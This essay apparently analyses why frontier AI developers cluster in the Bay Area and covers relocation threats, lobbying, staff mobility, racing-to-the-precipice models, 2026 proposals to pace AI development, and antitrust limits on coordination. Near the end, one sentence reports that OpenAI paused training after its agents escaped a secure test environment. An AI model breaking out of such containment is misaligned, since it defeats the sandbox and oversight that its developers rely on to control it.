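The model needs some adjustment before it can apply to AI, because its agglomeration rent comes from the cost of shipping goods and disappears when shipping is free. AI developers cluster mainly to be near skilled people. They deliver their products over the internet at almost no cost, so the model, taken literally, would imply that they have hardly any reason to cluster. Whether they would leave depends more on how much those skilled people would lose by working somewhere else.

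### What inventors lose by moving

The best-known estimate of how clusters affect inventors' productivity comes from patents. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) used data from 1971 to 2007 on 109,846 inventors in the United States who were in the top tenth by number of patents. A cluster here means the inventors in one field and one metropolitan area in a given year. The best inventors may choose to live in the Bay Area, which would raise average output there even if the location did nothing for them. Moretti therefore compared the same inventors' output in clusters of different sizes. Their output rose after they moved to a larger cluster and showed no sign of rising in the years before.

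Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where the cluster of inventors shrank for reasons that had little to do with most of them. Kodak employed about half the city's inventors in 1996, before digital photography destroyed the market for film. By 2007 the cluster had shrunk by about half relative to those in other cities. Inventors there who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography became about a fifth less productive, compared with similar inventors elsewhere.

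Across the whole sample, patents per inventor varied with cluster size raised to the power 0.0662, so a cluster 10% larger went with about two thirds of one percent more patents per inventor. By this formula, an inventor who moved to a cluster a tenth the size would produce about 14% fewer patents, and halving Rochester's cluster should have cut output per inventor by only 4% or 5%. Either losing a dominant employer does far more damage than an ordinary change in size, or Kodak's collapse hurt its neighbours in other ways, for instance by weakening the local economy.

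The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much output an inventor would lose by leaving the Bay Area, which had 26.1% of American computer-science inventors in 2007. The loss would be about 7% in Seattle, which had 8.3% of the inventors, and 9% in Austin, which had 5.9%. In Gainesville, Florida, the median cluster, it would be about 36%. A developer would therefore lose far more by moving to an ordinary city than to another technology centre. Moretti calculates that spreading inventors evenly over all American cities would reduce the country's patents by 11%, so the federal government also has a reason not to break up clusters.

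If a developer spends $2 billion a year on research staff, 9% of their output is worth $180 million at cost, far more than California's $1 million fines. But a rule that seriously slowed a developer's business could easily cost it more than $180 million. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month. Losing a tenth of one month's revenue would cost it about $270 million.

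These sums shouldn't be taken too literally, because patents from 1971 to 2007 are weak evidence about AI developers. Developers can keep their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them, and the data stop before video calls and remote work became routine. Moretti also estimated the effect of moving for individual inventors, whereas a developer that moved with all its staff would take part of its cluster along and so might lose less. But many of its best researchers might refuse to go, and they could join a rival without leaving San Francisco. Even a small loss of productivity could matter a lot to a company that is only a few months ahead of its competitors.

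Moretti's history of Seattle suggests that clusters are not permanent. Microsoft moved there from Albuquerque in 1979 because its founders wanted to be near their families, although Albuquerque then had the stronger software industry. Moretti estimates that by 2007 Microsoft's presence was making other computer scientists in Seattle about 8% more productive. A young company can easily leave a small cluster and become the centre of a new one. OpenAI would find it much harder to move today, but if it did, the developers it left behind would have less reason to stay.

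### What a move would escape

A developer can move its headquarters on paper while nearly all its engineers stay where they are. Heise's *Missing Link* describes how Google's founders responded to a proposed Californian wealth tax by moving various companies, including those that manage their yachts, to Nevada and Florida. That may save the founders a lot of money, but Google's researchers are still within reach of California's courts and inspectors. To change that, Google would have to move the researchers and give up much of the agglomeration rent.

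Moving its researchers out of a state wouldn't exempt a developer from a law that applies to everyone who sells there. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the catastrophic risks of large models, would have been such a law. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill* reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, responded to talk of an exodus by pointing out that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. To escape the bill, a developer would have had to withhold its models from Californians. It would have lost customers, but it could have kept its staff in San Francisco.

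Moving staff out of a state weakens powers that depend on access to people and premises, such as inspecting an office or protecting an employee who reports a danger. A state that wants its rules to keep applying after a developer leaves should therefore tie as many duties as it can to sales in the state, and accept that it may lose the rest. How much a developer gains by moving also depends on the destination. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with the strongest frontier safety laws, so a developer that moved from San Francisco to Chicago would gain little.

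Leaving the United States would be harder still. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares leaving to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. Politicians would treat the move as a threat to national power, and the company could expect to lose government contracts. The federal government might also be able to stop the move with export controls. Sending a model's weights to a new headquarters abroad would fit the ordinary meaning of "export" much better than the online use that the June order against Anthropic covered.

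Redwood Research also suggests that one departure might set off others, much as in Baldwin and Krugman's model. That would give a government reason to worry about the first departure, but also reason to react so harshly that no developer wants to be the first to leave.

### Threats to leave California

The debate over SB 1047 produced many warnings that developers would leave California, but it did not test them. In August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. OpenAI did not say that it itself would leave. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company had paused an expansion of its San Francisco offices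 because of regulatory uncertainty. If that is true, a place can lose some of an industry's growth before any company leaves.

Other developers were less worried. GZERO Media (2024) reported that Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and that Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, said California should probably pass it. Wiener said that the industry had also predicted an exodus over California's privacy laws, and that it never happened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the prediction that developers would leave because of it was never tested.

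Newsom had said in May that he didn't want to "cede this space to other states or other countries". He also gave other reasons for the veto, so fear of departures doesn't fully explain it. But a threat to leave can work on a governor who thinks there is even a small chance that it's real, whether or not the company intends to carry it out.

A more believable threat to leave came a year later, though it had little to do with AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California according to the Wall Street Journal* describes reports that OpenAI's leaders had talked about moving if the state blocked the company's conversion to a for-profit structure. About $19 billion of funding depended on the conversion, far more than any plausible estimate of the yearly agglomeration rent. OpenAI denied having any plans to leave, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives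 Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

After the veto, California passed SB 53, a milder law, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all still in the Bay Area. The theory of agglomeration rent predicts this, but the evidence is weak support for it, because the law costs these companies so little that they would probably have stayed even without a cluster. Anthropic's response to the June export order is a little more informative, because the company negotiated instead of trying to leave. It was still an American company in November, when it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

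A much harder test may come in 2027. On 18 November Newsom published an expert panel's recommendations for California. They would require independent auditors to test AI models, and would cut the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The state could also shut down AI agents in an emergency, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, add that California would be able to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that trains more powerful successors by itself. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said he would work with the legislature from January to enact the recommendations.

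Hiring auditors and filing reports faster would probably cost a developer less than the agglomeration rent it would lose by leaving. A cap on self-improvement might cost it far more, if it thought competitors elsewhere would carry on without one. Whether it left would then depend largely on the cap's scope. If the cap covered only research done in California, a developer could avoid it by moving the research to Texas. If it covered any developer that sells in California, moving the research wouldn't avoid it, though the state would struggle to check what happened in a laboratory in Austin.

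### Lobbying instead of leaving

An industry that can't easily leave has more reason to fight the rules where it is. Suppose a new rule would cost a developer $500 million a year. If leaving would cost $100 million a year, the developer would pay at most $100 million a year to defeat the rule, because above that amount leaving would be cheaper. If leaving would cost $2 billion a year, it would pay up to the full $500 million. In general, a developer would pay up to the cost of the rule or the cost of leaving, whichever is smaller. The cost of leaving includes the agglomeration rent the developer would give up, so the same rent that lets a government impose a costly rule can also raise the amount developers would spend to stop it.

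Developers have lobbied heavily in California, where the industry is based. Bloomberg Government's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (2026) describes a "lobbying blitz" against new rules there. Some of the requests are fairly modest. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to build European and federal safety commitments into its rules, so that a company could use the same work to satisfy several governments.

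Developers would gain more from federal preemption of state laws than from leaving California, because preemption would free them from the state's rules without separating them from its engineers. Preemption was also the central demand of Leading the Future, the industry's largest campaign group in the 2026 congressional elections. The group is a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the main donors.

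The industry was divided, however. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supported stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That total includes both sides, so it overstates how much the industry spent against regulation.

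Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed Bores, and Public First spent considerably more supporting him. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores but did not get a more sympathetic legislator, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation".

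The networks did worse in the general election. By late October, according to Sledge, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest expenditure was $4.8 million from Leading the Future's affiliates for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency groups together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Less than a third of the $250 million came from AI groups, so the count reflects cryptocurrency spending more than AI spending.

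The evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money is weak. Democrats won almost everywhere, and in a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. The candidates' losses also don't prove that the spending bought nothing, because most of the races were in safe seats, where a donation can't change the result but may get the donor a hearing afterwards.

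The defeats probably made legislators less afraid of the industry. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a stronger AI law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption of state rules, though President Trump would still have to sign it. The results alone don't justify that much optimism, but they probably didn't help the case for preemption.

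Leading the Future also met opposition inside the cluster. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Employees who can find equally good work nearby are in a strong position to object to their leaders' political spending.

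## How shared staff and ideas change the race between developers

In a cluster, engineers can join a rival without moving house, and they take what they know with them. This makes it hard for a developer to stay far ahead of its neighbours, and a developer with a small lead has less time to spend on safety. But people who have worked together may trust each other more, which could help their companies slow down together. Whether a cluster makes the race more or less dangerous depends on which effect is larger.

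### How know-how leaves a company

*Regional Advantage* (1994), by AnnaLee Saxenian, compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, a ring road around Boston lined with computer companies. Both regions led American electronics in the 1970s and ran into trouble in the 1980s. Japanese companies took much of the memory chip market from Silicon Valley, while workstations and personal computers destroyed the market for Boston's minicomputers. Silicon Valley recovered, but Route 128 mostly didn't. Between 1975 and 1990, Silicon Valley's companies created about 150,000 new technology jobs, roughly three times as many as Route 128's.

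Saxenian attributed the two regions' different fortunes to how they organised work. Boston's big companies made most of their own components, guarded their secrets and expected people to stay for a whole career. In Silicon Valley, engineers changed jobs often, drank with friends from rival companies and left to found start-ups, so lessons from one company soon reached the others. When a company failed, its staff took their experience to the next one. This explanation is convincing, but a comparison of two places can't rule out bad luck, and Boston happened to specialise in a product that was about to disappear.

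Ronald Gilson, a law professor, proposed a legal cause in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for a time after leaving. Massachusetts courts enforced reasonable non-competes, but California has refused to enforce nearly all of them since 1872. Trade secret law applies in both states, but it protects companies less well because a company has to discover and prove that a former employee used a particular secret. That is especially hard with tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain by practice and can't fully write down. A non-compete avoids this problem by keeping the employee out of the new job.

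Each company wants to keep its own staff while hiring everyone else's, so companies are unlikely to give up non-competes voluntarily. Gilson argued that California's law solved this problem by voiding non-competes for every company at once. The law is much older than the electronics industry, so Silicon Valley's success can't have caused it.

Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested whether people change jobs more often in Silicon Valley in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). They used a monthly government survey that records whether people still work for the same employer. Among college-educated men in the computer industry, about 2% changed employer in an average month, and the rate in Silicon Valley was about 40% higher. Rates were similar in computer clusters elsewhere in California, which suggests that state law matters as well as local culture. But outside the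 computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, so the law alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people move more.

Michigan provides better evidence that the law itself has an effect. In 1985 the state's legislature repealed an old statute and, apparently by accident, allowed non-competes. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that inventors there then changed employer about 8% less often, relative to inventors in states that still didn't enforce the clauses, which is a fairly modest effect. Neither study measured whether the people who moved took valuable knowledge with them.

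Even modest mobility can spread an idea quickly. Suppose that 20 people at a developer understand a new training method, and each has a 20% chance of joining a rival in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one joins a rival within six months is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Halving the yearly chance to 10% lowers this only to 65%. An enforceable one-year non-compete would have a much larger effect, since nobody who left could take the method to a rival for a year. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used such clauses for some staff in Britain, where courts can enforce them, and paid people while they waited.

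Californian employers, including Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe, also tried to limit job moves in the 2000s through secret agreements not to recruit each other's staff. The Justice Department sued in 2010, and those four companies later paid $415 million to settle a claim by their employees. So contract law and antitrust law both help engineers move between companies in Silicon Valley.

### Moves between frontier developers

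Staff move between the same few frontier developers. In 2025 Meta recruited heavily for its new superintelligence lab. It hired Shengjia Zhao from OpenAI, who became the lab's chief scientist, and the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

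In 2026 Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers within days of each other. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, went to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab in a year and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Barret Zoph, another of the four, had already returned to OpenAI and then left again, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*.

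Start-ups and acquisitions move knowledge too. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. He left Google and founded Character.ai, and Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring him back with part of the team. Investors call such a deal an "acqui-hire" because the buyer mainly wants the people. Nvidia has since done the same with Essential AI, whose staff included Ashish Vaswani, who also co-wrote the Transformer paper.

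According to Axios, such researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit other scientists. Their judgement and experience can help a trailing company catch up, but their ability to recruit can also widen a lead if the best people all want to join the leader. Before Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public, people had a strong financial reason to join them rather than Google, whose share price had less room to rise. Job moves therefore spread existing knowledge among rivals, but may also concentrate the people who will produce the next ideas at one or two companies.

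It is hard to say how often staff move between developers, because reporters follow famous researchers while ordinary engineers can leave unnoticed. A new hire also brings only part of what the old employer knew. Frequent departures interrupt projects, and companies can still sue over trade secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple employees, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information from job candidates.

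### A model of the race

The best-known model of how such a race affects safety comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

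A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as

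$$s-\Delta \leq (1-e)s, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. The probability of disaster is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = 1-\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Safety the leader can afford | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
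| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

If job moves shrink the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 and enmity between the teams stays the same, the risk of disaster rises from 70% to 90%. If the moves also cut enmity to a quarter, the risk is 60%, below the original 70%. With enmity at one third, the risk would stay at 70%. In general, a cluster makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

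The model is useful mainly for showing how the two effects trade off. Its percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure a real developer's lead or enmity on the model's scales.

It's quite uncertain whether a cluster reduces enmity. Someone with close friends at a rival may be less afraid of that rival succeeding. Developers also invest in one another and share cloud suppliers, so a company that loses the race may still get some of the profits. But some of the most bitter disputes in AI are between people who know each other well. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction, and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI before suing it. A researcher who owns millions of dollars of one company's shares also has a reason to care who wins.

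### More information and more competitors

A cluster also affects what developers know about each other's progress, through gossip and job interviews as well as through new hires. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own, and with teams that don't know even that. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. When it is small, a team can easily get ahead by taking risks. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

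| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), skill matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Low enmity (e = 0.25), risk-taking matters more (μ = 0.2) | 60% | 89% | 73% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but it isn't possible for developers that publish benchmark scores and hire each other's staff, so the realistic comparison is between the last two columns. In the upper row, learning about rivals makes disaster more likely, because the leader cuts its precautions when it knows that a rival is close behind. In the lower row, it makes disaster less likely. Leaks are therefore less worrying between developers on good terms, and the paper adds that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

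The number of competitors also matters. If everyone's capability is public, enmity is 1 and μ is 0.6, the average risk of disaster is 80% with two teams and 90% with five, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. A cluster makes it easy to found start-ups, which can add teams to the race. Former OpenAI staff, for example, founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Acquisitions reduce the number of teams, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, although a merger of two leading developers would worry competition authorities and concentrate power in fewer hands.

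Later models make the result less general. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, models a race with many rounds, in which a careless developer may suffer a setback or get caught. Developers gradually copy whichever strategy is most successful. If someone can dominate the field soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, which harms everyone else. If the race is long, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, so strict rules could do harm. The grim result therefore applies best when a developer could soon dominate the field. Many people at frontier developers now think this is the case, and that belief may itself make them behave as the model predicts.

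Han, Santos, Pereira and Lenaerts later worked with Theodor Cimpeanu on *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022), which simulates a race where each developer is influenced only by those it has links to. When a few developers have far more links than the rest, private and public interests conflict less often, and a regulator can influence the whole field by concentrating on those few. That's encouraging for an industry where most people have worked at OpenAI or Google, but simulated developers that copy each other's strategies are very different from real ones.

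Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni's *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2022) bears most closely on geographic concentration. They modelled developers who would all gain if everyone followed a safety guideline, but who each do better by ignoring it. Cooperation was most likely to survive in small groups where following the guideline required little sacrifice and people thought the risk of failure was high. A handful of American developers could well be a small enough group, and many of their staff are frightened. But a rule that seriously slowed AI development would require a large sacrifice.

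### Signs of cooperation in 2026

The clearest sign of low enmity between developers is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement their staff released in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and said competition stopped any one company or country from slowing down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the day it came out, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number later rose to 1,171.

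The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At least eight of the first 20 people listed had worked for another frontier developer. John Schulman, for instance, co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Schulman wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge means people know something and know that everyone else knows it. An engineer at OpenAI may privately want to slow down, but can't count on anyone at Anthropic wanting the same until both have said so in public.

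It is unclear how much of this is due to the cluster. The list gives signatories' employers and job titles but not where they live, and some of them work at Google DeepMind, much of which is in London. People who share a profession and read the same research might well have agreed even if they lived far apart. Signing also required little of them, and the signatories are a small minority of these companies' employees, especially at Google and Meta.

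On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that developers needed time for safety work to catch up. He proposed a plan with three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

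In the racing model, knowing about a rival's *capability* can make the race more dangerous, but developers need to know about each other's *safety* to keep an agreement. An embedded evaluator could help by confirming that a company had done its safety tests without telling competitors how capable its next model was. The same evaluators would probably work for several developers, so they would need strict rules about what they could pass on.

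Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably on the day the essay appeared. Before the end of the month, six AI companies had signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The White House was not asking anyone to slow down, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

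In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. One such limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. If a law made every American developer wait, the leader would keep its advantage over domestic rivals, because none of them could overtake it by skipping the wait.

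On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only when they have adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

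Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed the July statement. The measure was also familiar to them, because Kaplan and Amodei had worked on OpenAI's influential 2020 study of how prediction error falls as models grow. Two rivals with a shared research tradition could reach a technical disagreement within a week, which would probably take strangers much longer.

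Critics object that these companies are still racing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when the essay came out. In November more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

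Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the rest of the field, but argues that a leader can start a "race to the top" by making good safety practices attractive. The labour market is an important part of this argument. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Job moves could plausibly spread caution as well as technical knowledge in this way, but the only evidence here comes from the head of Anthropic, which benefits from the account.

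The racing model can include this effect. Suppose that better recruits and more customers earn back a share *k* of what safety costs a developer in speed. The score becomes *c* − (1 − *k*)*s*, and the leader can afford safety of up to

$$\frac{\Delta}{(1-k)\,e}$$

If safety work makes up for half the progress developers lose by doing it, a lead of 0.1 is worth as much as a lead of 0.2 was before, and the risk of disaster at full enmity falls from 90% to 80%. This is a real improvement, but the race is still very dangerous. Safety work would have to make up for nearly all the lost progress before competition alone made developers careful.

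Developers sometimes pause training without an agreement. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped from a secure test environment. But a pause after an accident is easier to justify to investors than a precautionary one. By early December developers had exchanged detailed proposals but hadn't agreed on any common limit to the pace of development, so the evidence for lower enmity is mostly statements rather than concessions.

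### What antitrust law allows

Even developers that trust each other can't simply agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks much like an agreement to produce less. Six days after Amodei's essay, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They say the companies made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

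The plaintiffs' evidence consists largely of the public replies to Amodei on 12 September. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they also cite the July statement by employees as an early stage of the plan. This evidence seems weak, because agreeing with an essay is not the same as promising to delay a product. But a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times the damage. If 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and six months of delay made the service worth 10% less to them, the damage would be $120 million and the award $360 million. Company lawyers may reasonably advise against a meeting that could help such a case.

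A good motive might not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they said it would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Developers would be making a very similar argument if they said they had agreed to slow down because competition makes AI unsafe.

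Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much larger request, for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. According to its headline, the administration thinks the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

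Agreements between developers warrant suspicion because one that protects the public from a dangerous model could also protect the largest developers from a cheaper one. The same few people would decide which purpose it served. Geographic concentration makes both honest cooperation and cartels easier to organize, as the secret hiring agreements of the 2000s showed.

Some cooperation is probably legal already. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Developers could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the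 plan. The letter would partly reassure developers and let officials set limits, but subscribers could still sue. One expert also suggested working through a standard-setting organisation.

The legal risk depends heavily on what developers agree to do. Telling a rival about a newly discovered way to misuse a model leaves both companies free to compete. In July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to exempt this kind of exchange (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Agreeing on a shared test for dangerous behaviour is somewhat riskier, because large companies could design it so that small ones fail. Agreements to set a shared release date or cap capability would do the most to slow a race, but they restrict competition directly.

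The law gives developers more freedom to act alone or go through the government than to make agreements with each other. The four subscribers say they don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to developers asking Congress for regulation. American courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore campaign together for a mandatory 60-day wait between models, but they would take a serious legal risk if they privately agreed to the same wait.

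## Whether knowledge stays where the experts are

The know-how that engineers carry between neighbouring companies may spread much more slowly overseas. If so, the governments that host frontier developers also have some control over who gets the technology next, and when. But if it spreads overseas almost as fast, a strict rule in California or Washington may delay a dangerous capability in the rest of the world by only a few months.

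Specialists in nuclear nonproliferation, the effort to stop more countries getting nuclear weapons, have argued for decades about whether knowledge stays where the experts are. Many of them think a weapon spreads slowly as long as few people have the tacit knowledge to build it. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A country that steals the blueprints for a weapon still has to learn by trial and error what the original builders learned from years of experience.

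### What bomb designers know

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case that knowledge stays where the experts are in a 1995 article, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They interviewed nuclear weapon designers at two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines of code, but they thought a prediction was pretty good if it came within 25% of the energy the bomb released. They needed judgement to decide when to trust the results. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of bomb design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

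A new nuclear weapons designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from eighty at the peak around 1976. *The Less Apparent Component*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, gives fifty as the number at the height of the Cold War. That is probably too low for the peak, but the group was small on either count.

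The designers had a stake in the answer. Some of the testimony came from the campaign against a ban on nuclear tests, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that a profession under threat may exaggerate how much depends on its judgement. Judgement matters most for small, highly optimised warheads, because the physics of a large, crude bomb leaves more room for error.

Livermore's first nuclear tests are a common example of what documents can't teach. The laboratory opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's diagrams and data, but few of its staff had designed a bomb. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both fizzled, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

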